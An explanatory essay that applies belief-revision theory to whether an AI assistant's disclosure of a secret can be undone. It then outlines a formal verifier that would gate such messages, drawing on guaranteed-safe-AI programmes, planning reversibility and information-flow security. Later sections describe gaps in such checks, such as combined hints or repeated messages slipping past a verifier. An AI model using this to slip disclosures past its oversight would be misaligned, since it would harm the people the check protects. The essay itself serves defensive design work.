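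In general, if a base A does not imply *p*, contracting A ∪ {*p*} by *p* removes only *p*. The success postulate ensures that *p* is removed. Suppose another sentence *r* were removed too. By the relevance postulate, some subset of A ∪ {*p*} would not imply *p* by itself but would imply it together with *r*. That subset cannot contain *p*, so it is part of A. Since *r* is not *p*, it also belongs to A. A would then imply *p*, which contradicts the assumption.

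Two people can also come to have the same belief set while their bases still differ. Suppose Ben's base is {*q*} and Carla's is {*p* if and only if *q*}. When both learn *p*, they have the same belief set, the consequences of *p* and *q*. If both then give up *p*, each returns to their original base.

The guarantee does not cover a base that already implied *p*. If Ben's base is {*p* and *q*}, and he adds *p* and then gives it up, he has to delete both sentences and loses *q*, which he believed before the message. The guarantee also does not cover messages that contradict the base. If Ben starts from {¬*p*, *q*}, he deletes ¬*p* and adds *p*, and when he gives up *p* he is left with {*q*}. He keeps his belief about the price, but inclusion prevents ¬*p* from coming back.

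In *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, Booth, Chopra and colleagues abandon inclusion to allow such returns. In one of their models, a person keeps every sentence they have received, in order of arrival. To work out what they believe, they go through the list from newest to oldest and accept each sentence consistent with those already accepted. To remove *p*, they go through the list again and skip any sentence that, together with those already accepted, would imply *p*.

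Suppose Ben has heard ¬*p*, then *q*, then *p*. He accepts *p* and *q* and rejects ¬*p*, so he believes that the board accepted a high price. To remove *p*, he skips it, accepts *q*, and now accepts ¬*p* too, which restores the beliefs he had before he heard *p*. This works for any list in which *p* is the newest item, provided he did not believe *p* before hearing it. The sentences he accepted before then did not together imply *p*, so he accepts them all again. Any sentence he rejected before then still contradicts those already accepted, and since a contradiction implies everything, including *p*, he skips it again.

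A retraction can have wider effects once further messages have arrived. Johnson and Shapiro, in *Improving Recovery for Belief Bases*, describe a case where removing one belief lets an old one return, which then forces out a third belief that had not supported the first. Their system, reconsideration, stores every sentence that was ever in the base, with an order of preference among them, and can recompute the best consistent selection at any time. If someone comes to prefer ¬*p* to *p*, ¬*p* returns, and so may other beliefs that *p* had displaced.

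Johnson and Shapiro have a different intuition about cases like Cleopatra's. They hold that if a person gives up "*s* or *d*" and later accepts it again, the retraction was a mistake in hindsight and all its effects should be undone, including the loss of *s* and *d*. That seems right if the person had independent grounds for *s* and *d*, but not if both beliefs came from a novel. Neither a list of sentences nor an order of preference records which is the case.

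### One step only

A defender of belief sets could reply that AGM can represent the missing information in the selection function, which picks the best subsets in partial meet contraction and may differ between people with the same belief set. If Ben's function selects the consequences of *q* over those of "*p* if and only if *q*", he returns to *q* when he gives up *p*. Gärdenfors likewise argues that belief sets can reproduce much of the computational advantage of bases if they are combined with a ranking of how firmly a person holds each belief.

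But in the original theory, a selection function belongs to one particular belief set. Fermé and Hansson call AGM contraction and revision "one shot" operations because they produce a new belief set without a new selection function. Ben begins with a function for the consequences of *q*. Learning *p* gives him a different belief set, and AGM doesn't specify a selection function for it, so the theory doesn't determine which of the three outcomes he reaches when he gives up *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a small change to the definition that lets one function serve for every belief set, but this adds no requirements beyond the usual postulates. Even if Ben returns to believing only *q*, AGM doesn't determine whether he would respond to the next message as he would have before the disclosure.

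## Can further evidence bring back an agent's full ordering of beliefs?

AGM does not specify how Ben will respond to his next message. Darwiche and Pearl objected in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997) that it therefore permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and they proposed that revision operate on a richer epistemic state. *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* explains that such a state contains conditional beliefs, such as what Ben would think about the price if he learned *p*, as well as a belief set. A plausibility order represents both the conditional beliefs and the belief set.

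A revision rule takes an order and a message and returns a new order. It deletes no worlds, so Ben never becomes certain of *p*, as he would after a public announcement, and later messages can change his mind. Whether they can also restore his original order exactly depends on the rule.

### Three ways to reorder four worlds

Suppose Ben thinks that the board probably refused, and that a refusal is likelier at a low price and an acceptance at a high one. His order is

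refused-low > refused-high > accepted-high > accepted-low,

where ">" means "more plausible than". (Below, "=" joins equally plausible worlds.) In fact the board accepted a high price, and the assistant now tells Ben *p*. Write min(*p*) for the most plausible worlds where *p* is true, which here means accepted-high alone.

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares ten revision rules. Three of them are enough to show how much they differ:

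- Natural revision moves min(*p*) to the front and changes nothing else.
- Lexicographic revision puts every world where *p* is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
- Severe revision moves min(*p*) to the front and puts all other worlds that were at least as plausible as min(*p*) on one level behind it. Less plausible worlds keep their places.

| Rule | Ben's order after learning *p* |
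|---|---|
| Natural | accepted-high > refused-low > refused-high > accepted-low |
| Lexicographic | accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-low > refused-high |
| Severe | accepted-high > refused-low = refused-high > accepted-low |

Under all three rules, Ben now believes that the board accepted a high price. Severe revision also makes him doubt his earlier view that a refused low price was more likely than a refused high one, because someone who was wrong about one thing may have been wrong about related things too.

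The rules give different results if Ben next hears that the price was low. Under lexicographic revision, he concludes that the board accepted a low price. Under the other two, he concludes that it refused one, so he drops *p* because of a message that is compatible with *p*. Natural revision has long had critics, and *Restrained Revision* (Booth, Chopra and Meyer, 2005) calls one of Darwiche and Pearl's arguments against it convincing. Lexicographic revision makes *p* "strongly believed", in the terminology of *Extending the Harper Identity to Iterated Belief Change* (Booth and Chandler, 2016), which means that Ben will give up *p* after the next message only if that message contradicts it.

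Darwiche and Pearl proposed four conditions on how a message *p* may change the order. Worlds where *p* is true keep their order among themselves, and so do worlds where *p* is false. Under the other two conditions, a world where *p* is true stays more plausible than a world where *p* is false if it was more plausible before, and stays at least as plausible if it was at least as plausible before. Natural and lexicographic revision meet all four conditions. Severe revision violates the second because it puts refused-low and refused-high on the same level.

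### Broken ties

Now suppose that Ben starts out believing that the price was high, with no view about the board:

accepted-high = refused-high > accepted-low = refused-low.

Natural revision by *p* turns this into

accepted-high > refused-high > accepted-low = refused-low.

To restore the first order, a later message would have to make accepted-high and refused-high equally plausible again. Liberatore proves that no message can do this under natural revision. The rule may split a level in two, but it never merges levels, so two worlds on different levels stay on different levels after every later message. Lexicographic revision also only splits levels, so it cannot restore the tie either.

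Natural revision can restore the old order if the disclosure broke no ties between worlds. Liberatore's method is to revise by each level of the desired order in turn, starting with the least plausible. This works whenever worlds that are tied in the desired order are also tied in the current one. Together, the two results show that later messages can restore the old order under natural revision if and only if the disclosure broke none of its ties. The same is true of lexicographic revision, because the two rules give the same result when all the worlds where a message is true are on one level.

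Take Ben's first order again, which had no ties. After natural revision by *p*, four messages bring it back:

| Ben hears that the board | His order afterwards |
|---|---|
| accepted a low price | accepted-low > accepted-high > refused-low > refused-high |
| accepted a high price | accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-low > refused-high |
| refused a high price | refused-high > accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-low |
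| refused a low price | refused-low > refused-high > accepted-high > accepted-low |

Three of these messages are false, and Ben believes each of them when he hears it. The last two would have been enough on their own, but both are false.

A simple denial, "the board refused", restores Ben's beliefs but not his order. Under natural revision it leaves him with

refused-low > accepted-high > refused-high > accepted-low.

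Ben again believes that the board refused a low price. But if he now hears that the price was high, he will conclude that the board accepted it, whereas before the disclosure he would have concluded that the board refused it. Under lexicographic revision, the same denial restores his original order exactly, because he had ranked both worlds where the board refused above both where it accepted.

No series of true messages could have done this. Suppose all of Ben's beliefs are true. A true message cannot contradict them, so under the AGM postulates he adds it to what he believes. He gives up no beliefs and they all remain true, so the same argument applies to the next true message. After the disclosure Ben believes that the board accepted a high price, which is true, so true messages will never make him give up *p*.

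This protection depends on Ben's other beliefs. If the board had accepted a low price, he would have been right about the board after the disclosure but wrong about the price. Under natural or severe revision, the true message "the price was low" would then have led him to believe that the board had refused.

### Returning to complete ignorance

Someone who knows nothing about a subject has a flat order, with all worlds on one level. Liberatore proves that no revision can lead back to this order under two common assumptions: the agent believes each new message, and revising by a tautology (a sentence true in every world) changes nothing.

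Suppose revising some order by a sentence A produced the flat order. By the first assumption, A is true in all the most plausible worlds of the new order. All worlds are equally plausible in a flat order, so A is true in all of them and is a tautology. By the second assumption, revising by A changed nothing, so the original order was already flat.

Severe revision is not limited to splitting levels, and it can reach every order except the flat one. Take the case where *p* broke the tie between accepted-high and refused-high. Severe revision by *p* has the same result there as natural revision. If Ben then hears "the board accepted a low price", his order becomes

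accepted-low > accepted-high = refused-high = refused-low.

If Ben next hears "the price was high", both high-price worlds move to the front and the two low-price worlds share the level behind them, which restores his original order. The first of the two messages had to be false, because all of his beliefs were true after the disclosure.

The results for the ten rules are as follows:

| Rules | Can a broken tie return? | Can complete ignorance return? | Can every other order be reached from any order? |
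|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | no | no | no |
| Severe, moderate severe, deep severe, very radical | yes | no | yes |
| Full meet, plain severe | yes | no | no |
| Radical | yes | yes | no |

Restrained revision resembles natural revision but also breaks ties in favour of the message at every level. Very radical revision puts all worlds that contradict the message on one level. Full meet revision puts every world outside min(*p*) on one level, so it leaves at most two levels. Moderate, deep and plain severe revision are variants of severe revision.

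The proof about ignorance does not apply to radical revision because radical revision violates the first assumption. It treats the least plausible worlds as impossible. If Ben hears something that is true only in such worlds, he does not accept it, and his order becomes flat. But radical revision can never turn a flat order into one with more than two levels.

None of the ten rules can turn every order into every other on its own, but Liberatore points out that agents could combine them. Lexicographic revision can reverse an order but cannot merge its levels. Full meet revision can merge them, though it cannot reverse an order with three or more levels. Using both, an agent can reach every order except the flat one. Even when a suitable sequence of revisions exists, it may be of little practical use. The sequence for severe revision first removes nearly all the agent's beliefs and then rebuilds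 the desired order level by level, even if that order differs only slightly from the current one.

### Contraction can repair a tie

Revision always adds a belief, whereas the company wants Ben to give one up. Natural contraction by *p* puts two groups of worlds on the front level: those that are already the most plausible, and the most plausible of those where *p* is false. It leaves the rest of the order alone. In the case where *p* broke a tie, it takes

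accepted-high > refused-high > accepted-low = refused-low

back to

accepted-high = refused-high > accepted-low = refused-low,

which is exactly what Ben started with. This works whenever he had no view about *p* beforehand. His front level then contained some worlds where *p* is true and some where it is false. Natural revision moves the first group ahead of the second, and natural contraction puts the two groups back together.

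The operation, called natural contraction, was invented for another purpose. Ramachandran, Nayak and Orgun (2011), in *Three Approaches to Iterated Belief Contraction*, define it by two conditions: both groups move to the front, and all other worlds keep their order relative to one another. Booth and Chandler get the same operation by extending the Harper identity from belief sets to orders. They combine Ben's current order with the one he would have after learning ¬*p*. In one version, the front levels of both orders together form the new front level, the front levels of what remains form the next, and so on. If Ben revises naturally, the result is natural contraction.

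If Ben at first believed that the board had refused, natural contraction does not restore his order. After the disclosure in the example without ties, it produces

accepted-high = refused-low > refused-high > accepted-low.

Ben is now undecided about the board, although he once had an opinion.

The contraction also has to suit the revision. If Ben starts with the tied order and revises lexicographically by *p*, he gets

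accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-high > refused-low.

Natural contraction restores the tie between the high-price worlds but leaves accepted-low ahead of refused-low. Lexicographic contraction ranks the accepted worlds and the refused worlds separately, then puts the best of each group on the first level, the second best on the next, and so on. That restores the original order here, but it would put the best accepted world level with the best refused one even if Ben had originally thought one of them more plausible.

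Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, look for the weakest condition that makes contraction after revision well behaved. They require that revising by *p* not change which of the worlds where *p* is false are most plausible. Under this condition, if Ben had no view about *p*, revising and then contracting by *p* returns him to his old belief set, one of three outcomes that belief sets alone left open. If he already believed *p*, he ends up with the beliefs he would have had after contracting by *p* without hearing the message. If he believed ¬*p*, the AGM postulates already prevent him from returning to his old belief set.

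This condition is weaker than Darwiche and Pearl's second one, which also fixes the order of less plausible worlds. Chopra and colleagues think the stronger condition is too strict. In their example, we believe that George is an armed robber, and think that if he is not, he most likely had an illegal gun. A detective tells us that he has no criminal record. She later finds a file on him, which must come from either the stack for illegal guns or the stack for shoplifting. Darwiche and Pearl's condition forces us to conclude that the file is for an illegal gun. The weaker condition lets us remain undecided, because it allows less plausible worlds to change places. For the same reason, it guarantees only that a person's beliefs return, not the whole order.

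Chopra and colleagues also assume that both pieces of information come from the same source. They argue that if someone makes us give up a belief and then takes back what they said, we no longer have a reason for giving it up. A second source that contradicts the first does not remove that reason.

### Why a plausibility update cannot do the same

Natural contraction specifies what Ben's new order should be, but not what kind of event would produce it. Dynamic epistemic logic does describe events, and in its plausibility version, agents rank possible events as well as worlds. After the update, the world-event pair (*x*, *e*) is more plausible than (*y*, *f*) if the agent considers *e* more plausible than *f*, or considers the two events equally plausible and *x* more plausible than *y*. The newest information therefore takes priority, and the old order only breaks ties between equally plausible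 events.

Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no such update can turn a strict preference between two worlds into a tie. In their example, Bob tells Alice only that her office door might be open. She should end up undecided, but she cannot, because the rule makes two pairs equally plausible only if the agent considers their events equally plausible and already considered their original worlds equally plausible. Alice preferred the closed world to the open one, and every copy of those worlds inherits that preference, so a copy of one can never be tied with a copy of the other.

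This result does not depend on Liberatore's and covers a different kind of update, in which agents may disagree about which event took place. It also means no plausibility update can restore Ben's order once *p* has broken the tie between accepted-high and refused-high.

Ben could still become undecided about the board in another way. After the disclosure, accepted-low and refused-low remain tied. If he hears and believes that the price was low, both become most plausible to him, and he no longer believes *p*. That meets the weakest standard of restoration, loss of the fact, but leaves him with a false belief about the price.

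### Ranks and probabilities

An order records which of two worlds is more plausible but not by how much. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions supply this information by giving each world a numerical rank. The most plausible worlds have rank 0, and higher ranks mean greater disbelief. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. Huber's *Ranking Theory* presents the theory as a solution to the problem of repeated revision.

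A message about *p* now consists of two numbers, a new rank *m* for *p* and a new rank *n* for ¬*p*, at least one of which must be 0. For this case, the rule that *Belief Revision II* (2013) calls Spohn conditionalization amounts to

new rank of *x* = old rank of *x* − old rank of *p* + *m*, if *p* is true at *x*,

new rank of *x* = old rank of *x* − old rank of ¬*p* + *n*, if *p* is false at *x*.

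Each group of worlds moves up or down as a block, so distances within the group never change. Suppose Ben's ranks are those in the first row below. The disclosure gives *p* rank 0 and ¬*p* rank 1. A correction then restores their old ranks, 2 for *p* and 0 for ¬*p*.

| | Refused-low | Refused-high | Accepted-high | Accepted-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After the disclosure | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
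| After the correction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The disclosure made refused-high and accepted-low equally plausible, and the correction separated them again. A correction can also restore ties that a disclosure broke. If Ben had no view about *p* before the disclosure, *p* and ¬*p* both had rank 0, and a correction that returns both to rank 0 restores every broken tie. He then believes neither *p* nor ¬*p*, so the same rule covers contraction as well as revision.

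Ben's order alone would not have been enough to predict the disclosure's effect. If accepted-low had started with rank 3 instead of 4, his order would have been the same at first, but after the disclosure accepted-low would have been level with refused-low instead of refused-high. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez show more generally that plausibility orders cannot represent every epistemic state used in theories of repeated revision. They also show that ranking functions can, under an assumption they consider very reasonable. Someone could therefore regain their old order and still respond to later messages differently than they would have before.

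Richard Jeffrey's rule does for probabilities what Spohn's does for ranks. When the probability of *p* changes from P(*p*) to P′(*p*), the rule multiplies the probability of each world where *p* is true by P′(*p*)/P(*p*), and that of each other world by P′(¬*p*)/P(¬*p*). Suppose Ben at first gives *p* a probability of 0.3, the disclosure raises this to 0.9, and a correction lowers it to 0.3 again:

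| | Accepted-high | Accepted-low | Refused-high | Refused-low | P(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| After the disclosure | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| After the correction | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The probability that the price was high rises from 0.59 to 0.77 and falls back to 0.59, although neither message mentioned the price. Throughout, Ben gives a high price a probability of 0.8 if the board accepted and 0.5 if it refused. The rule does not change these conditional probabilities, which is why a second update can undo the first.

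Strict conditioning, which makes *p* certain, cannot be reversed. It would give the four worlds probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Later multiplication cannot raise a zero, and Jeffrey's rule would have to divide by P(¬*p*), which is now 0. The old probabilities of the worlds where *p* is false are also lost, since someone who started with 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 would have reached the same result. In ranking theory, the counterpart to certainty is infinite rank, and under Spohn's rule a sentence with infinite rank must keep it.

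The disclosure can therefore be reversed only if it left Ben less than certain of *p* and someone has a record of his earlier probability, since he could have reached 0.9 from either 0.3 or 0.5.

If Ben has learned other things in the meantime, even a record of the old probability is not enough. Suppose that after the disclosure he finds evidence that is four times as likely if the price was high as if it was low. Without the disclosure, this evidence would have raised his probability for *p* from 0.3 to about 0.37, because a high price makes acceptance more likely. Resetting *p* to 0.3 would erase that effect. The correction should instead divide his current odds by 21, because the original message multiplied the odds of *p* by 21 (from 3:7 to 9:1). This gives the right answer of about 0.37.

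Ben must also accept the correction. Neither Jeffrey's rule nor Spohn's gives him a reason to, and people do not always respond to corrections as intended.

### Rules that remember their messages

A revision rule can also be reversible because the agent stores every message. The computer scientist Odile Papini has worked on operators that keep such a history. A simple version, which reproduces lexicographic revision, gives each world a list of numbers. The last number is the world's level in the original order, counting from 0. Each new message adds a 0 to the front of the list if the message is true in that world and a 1 if it is false. The more plausible of two worlds is the one with the smaller number at the first place where their lists differ.

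For the order where Ben had no view about the board, the lists are (0) for the two high-price worlds and (1) for the two low-price worlds. After he learns *p*, they are as follows:

- accepted-high: (0, 0)
- accepted-low: (0, 1)
- refused-high: (1, 0)
- refused-low: (1, 1)

This gives the order accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-high > refused-low, as lexicographic revision should. Deleting the first digit of each list restores the original order, including its ties. Ben can also delete the digit for an older message, which gives him the order he would have had if he had received every message except that one.

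This does not contradict Liberatore's theorem, which is about how further messages can change an order. Deleting a digit is not a revision by any sentence, and it uses information that the current order does not contain. For example, someone who started with accepted-high > accepted-low > refused-high > refused-low would have the same order as Ben after the disclosure, but deleting a digit would return each of them to their own original order.

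## How could a safety verifier classify a disclosure as irreversible?

Whether Ben can return to his earlier state depends on how he revises his beliefs, which the company cannot observe. The company could instead use the standard model, in which he never stops knowing what he has learned, and have a program work out who would learn what from each of the assistant's messages. Some AI safety researchers already propose checking AI systems against mathematical models, and the field of automated planning has a definition of an action that nobody can undo.

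### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. They have three components. A world model describes how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof does not cover anything the world model leaves out.

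The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

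The programme has also cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

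Verifying software has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But people who receive messages do not follow exact rules as compiled code does. The possible applications Ammann lists range from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains, and none concerns what the recipients of a message come to know.

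### Reversible actions in planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes which actions lead from a given state to a goal. In the simplest form of planning, a state is a list of true facts. An action has preconditions, and it adds facts to the list or deletes them. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber study how an agent can return to the state it was in before it acted. They point out that this differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally does not know which state it has to return to. They call actions that cannot be reversed "committed choices".

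Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a broader definition. Let S be a set of states, and write *a*[*s*] for the state that results from action *a* in state *s*. The action is S-reversible if, for every state *s* in S where it can happen, there is a sequence of actions π such that

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

If the same π restores every state in S, the action is uniformly S-reversible and π is its reverse plan. Uniform reversibility therefore requires something close to an inverse operation, while S-reversibility allows a different restoring sequence for each state.

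*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, proves that an action is uniformly reversible across all states only if its preconditions already include every fact that it or its reverse plan mentions. Suppose a planner represents the message to Ben as an action that adds the fact "Ben knows *p*". To be uniformly reversible, the message would need that fact as a precondition, so the assistant could send it only if Ben already knew *p*. Without that precondition, no single plan could restore both a state where Ben already knew *p* and one where he did not, even if the planner could make him forget.

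*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs and uncertain outcomes. In its example, each action a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. After the agent has placed an order, getting the item back into the cart costs at least 3 if the order has not shipped (cancel, search, add) and at least 12 if it has. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again.

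They call an action weakly reversible if every outcome has some possible way back, and strongly reversible if some policy is sure to lead back eventually. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before acting unless it has an acceptable limit on the worst-case cost of recovery.

### Why the state must include the recipients

A planner cannot detect a disclosure if its states list only ordinary facts. The board has accepted the offer and the minutes are in the archive both before and after the assistant emails Ben. If the state also lists the contents of Ben's inbox, the message adds one fact, which the assistant can remove by deleting the email. The planner would then classify the disclosure as reversible in one action, like adding an item to a cart.

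*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can revise work in progress, leaves room for the same mistake. It separates the agent's epistemic state (its own context and beliefs) from the world state (what its actions have changed outside it). Cutting off the latest part of the context always restores the agent's epistemic state, so the theory classifies actions by their effect on the world state. Some leave it unchanged, some have an exact inverse, and for others the agent can only compensate. Unless the modeller counts Ben's knowledge as part of the world state, telling him about the board is classified as changing nothing. Cutting the assistant's context would delete its memory of telling him, but Ben would still know about the board.

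A verifier can use Kripke models as states and event models as actions. A sequence of actions then leads back to the original state *s* if the final model is bisimilar to the original one. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) uses such states in games where a controller chooses events to reach a goal about what the agents know, while an environment makes its own moves.

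### A test for disclosures

These parts have all been published, but the following test combines them as an illustration, and nobody seems to have published or implemented it as a whole. The closest working example is in cloud management, where Morak and colleagues report that reversibility checks have been used to confirm that users can undo an operation or to warn them that it is permanent.

1. List the protected facts and the recipients who should not come to know them. Mark each fact as fixed or replaceable. If *p* is protected, "not *p*" must be too, since either one would reveal the board's decision.
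2. Write down the current Kripke model and an event model for the message. The event model must specify what has to be true for the assistant to send the message, who receives it, and who notices or suspects that someone else has received it.
3. Compute the product update. If a recipient has no links left from the actual world, stop, because that recipient now believes everything and the model is useless for this purpose. If the new model is bisimilar to the old one, return "no change".
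4. If some recipient now knows a fixed protected fact that they did not know before, return "irreversible".
5. If the protected facts that recipients have newly learned are all replaceable, return "reparable by changing the fact".
6. If nobody has learned a protected fact, look for a restoring sequence among the events that the company could bring about. If there is one, return "reversible" and the sequence.
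7. If the search reaches its limit without finding one, treat the disclosure as irreversible.

Step 4 needs no search because the preservation proof covers all later events that leave *p* unchanged. The certificate for a message to Ben has three parts. It names a world where *p* is false that he could not rule out before the message. It lists all the worlds he cannot rule out afterwards and shows that *p* is true in each. It also cites the entry in the specification that marks *p* as fixed. Anyone can check the first two parts by following Ben's links. Together, the certificate and the theorem show that even the weakest grade of restoration, in which Ben loses the fact, is impossible in the model.

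The entry that marks *p* as fixed is harder to check. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend more on specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. For this test, people would have to check the lists of facts and recipients, the event model, and whether each fact is correctly marked as fixed or replaceable.

The specification can also protect what people know about each other. If Carla should not find out that Ben knows whether the board accepted, the verifier can treat "Ben knows whether the board accepted" as a fixed fact once it is true, because it is a positive sentence about a past event.

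The search in step 6 helps in cases like Carla's unfounded suspicion that Ben had been told about the board. It would find that Ben can restore the original model by publicly stating that he doesn't know. But the company cannot make him say this, so in the terms of Canonaco and colleagues the way back is only a possible one. A stricter verifier would look for a strategy that works whatever Ben does, which is the kind of problem Maubert and colleagues study.

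The verifier can skip the search if the message has made true a positive sentence that was previously false and concerns only fixed facts, because no restoring sequence exists in that case. If the search runs out of time, treating the disclosure as irreversible is cautious, but the verifier should record that it has no proof, since a longer search might have found a restoring sequence.

### Five messages

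Suppose the specification protects three facts from Ben and Carla: the board's decision, whether the price was above 50 dollars, and the office door code. The decision and the price are fixed, while the door code is replaceable. The board accepted a price above 50 dollars. The assistant knows this, but Ben and Carla consider all four combinations of decision and price possible. The door code has its own model with 10,000 worlds.

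| Message | Worlds before | Worlds after | What recipients newly know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement: "The board accepted" | 4 | 2 | Ben and Carla know the decision | irreversible |
| The same message, sent secretly to Ben | 4 | 6 | Ben knows the decision | irreversible |
| Public hint: "If the board accepted, the price was above 50 dollars" | 4 | 3 | no protected fact | irreversible |
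| Retraction of the public statement | 2 | 2 | nothing | no change |
| Public disclosure of the door code | 10,000 | 1 | Ben and Carla know the code | reparable by changing the fact |

Ben and Carla both learn a fixed protected fact from the public statement, so step 4 returns "irreversible" for both. The secret message produces six worlds. In two of them the assistant wrote to Ben, and in the other four nothing happened. From the actual world, Ben has links only to the two worlds with a message, and the board accepted in both. Carla has links only to the four worlds where nothing happened. Step 4 therefore returns "irreversible" only for Ben.

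After the hint, Ben and Carla still know neither the decision nor the price, so the test moves on to step 6. No restoring sequence exists, because "Ben knows that the board did not accept a low price" is a new positive sentence about fixed facts. But nearly every informative message is irreversible by this standard, including "yesterday's staff meeting started late", so the label is useful only if the verifier also reports what people learned and whether that information was protected.

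Two hints can also together reveal what neither reveals alone. If the assistant later says, "If the board refused, the price was above 50 dollars", only the two high-price worlds remain, and Ben and Carla know the price. The verifier detects this only if it updates its model after every message it lets through. If it starts from the original four worlds each time, it will approve both hints.

Suppose the company then retracts its public statement by saying, "We withdraw what we said about the board." It could say this whatever the board had decided, so the event removes no worlds and the test returns "no change" for the retraction. The original statement is still irreversible. If the company instead lies and announces that the board refused, anyone who takes the announcement as truthful loses all their links, and the test stops at step 3.

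A retraction can itself be a disclosure. Suppose the assistant answered Ben's question privately, and Carla is unsure whether it did. The company then tells everyone, "Ben should disregard the answer we sent him about the board." Carla learns that Ben has the answer. If the specification protects that fact, the retraction is an irreversible disclosure, even though Carla still doesn't know what the board decided.

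The door code is the only one of the five cases with a repair, because the company can draw a new code at random. But until somebody changes the code, Ben and Carla can open the door. The result would also be "irreversible" if the specification protected the code in use on Monday, since that is a fixed fact.

### The precedent in information-flow security

Researchers in information-flow security ask what an attacker can work out about secret data from a program's visible outputs. Askarov and Sabelfeld introduced a property called gradual release, which tracks how the attacker's knowledge develops while the program runs. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) explains how such definitions represent knowledge. If *o* is everything the attacker has observed so far, the attacker's knowledge is the set

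*k*(*o*) = {initial memories from which the program could have produced *o*}.

An attacker knows more when fewer secrets remain possible. For example, suppose a lock's program stores a secret four-digit code and prints "wrong" when somebody enters 0000. If the attacker at first considers all 10,000 codes possible, seeing this output leaves 9,999.

The set contains initial memories, and further outputs can only shrink it, much as public announcements can only delete worlds. The secrets in this model are therefore fixed facts, such as what the door code was on Monday.

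*Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) points out that a shrinking set suits policies on declassification, which allow a program to release a secret, but not policies on erasure. Erasure requires the attacker's uncertainty to increase again. Dynamic release, the policy that the paper enforces, therefore applies to what an attacker could learn from each output separately, not from the whole series.

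*Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) describes how Askarov and Chong instead changed the attacker model. They model a forgetful attacker as a machine with a set of internal states and a rule for how each observed value changes its state. The attacker's knowledge is the set of initial memories that could have led to its current state, so an attacker with only one state remembers nothing.

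A program that is secure against an attacker who remembers everything may be insecure against one who forgets. Suppose the policy permits a program to output a secret on Monday but not on Tuesday, and the program outputs it on both days. An attacker with a perfect memory learns nothing new on Tuesday, so there is no violation under a definition based on new knowledge. An attacker who has forgotten Monday's output learns the secret on a day when the policy forbids it. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) describes such repeated outputs as "old news" that definitions assuming perfect recall miss.

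The test for disclosures has the same gap. Suppose the assistant told Ben about the board's decision last year, when this was allowed, but the specification now protects that fact. If the assistant repeats the message, the test returns "no change" because it assumes perfect recall, even though Ben may have forgotten. That assumption is cautious when checking whether the effect of a disclosure will last, but not when checking whether repeating it is harmless. For repeated messages, the verifier could run the test again from a model in which Ben no longer knows the fact.

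### Forbidding, approving and limiting disclosures

The simplest rule for a specification is to forbid any message that would irreversibly reveal a protected fact. The rule has to apply whichever way the fact turned out. Suppose Ben asks whether the board accepted, and the verifier blocks "yes" but allows "no" because only an acceptance is secret. If Ben knows this and gets no answer, he can conclude that the board accepted. In the event model, silence has the precondition *p*, so the test classifies it as irreversible, just like "yes". If the verifier blocks both answers, silence is possible in every world and Ben learns nothing from it.

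Some irreversible disclosures are still worth making. The specification can require human approval for these, as Canonaco and colleagues suggest for actions that are hard to reverse. A request that quotes the message reveals its content to the approver, who is therefore also a recipient. If nobody with permission to know the board's decision is available, the request can omit the decision and state only that Ben would learn it.

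A limit on the cost of undoing an action can reduce the number of approval requests. The company might let the assistant give a courier a temporary door code without asking, because replacing the code costs little. An email to Ben is different, even if the company can recall unopened messages, because Ben might read it first, and the company could not then undo the disclosure. Even weak reversibility requires that every possible outcome can be undone, so the verifier should classify the email as irreversible before the assistant sends it.

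A specification can also limit how much recipients learn. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* treats a release policy as an upper bound on the knowledge an attacker gains. For the takeover, the limit might require Ben and Carla to each still consider at least three of the four worlds possible. This would allow either hint but not both, and would block the public statement and the secret message.

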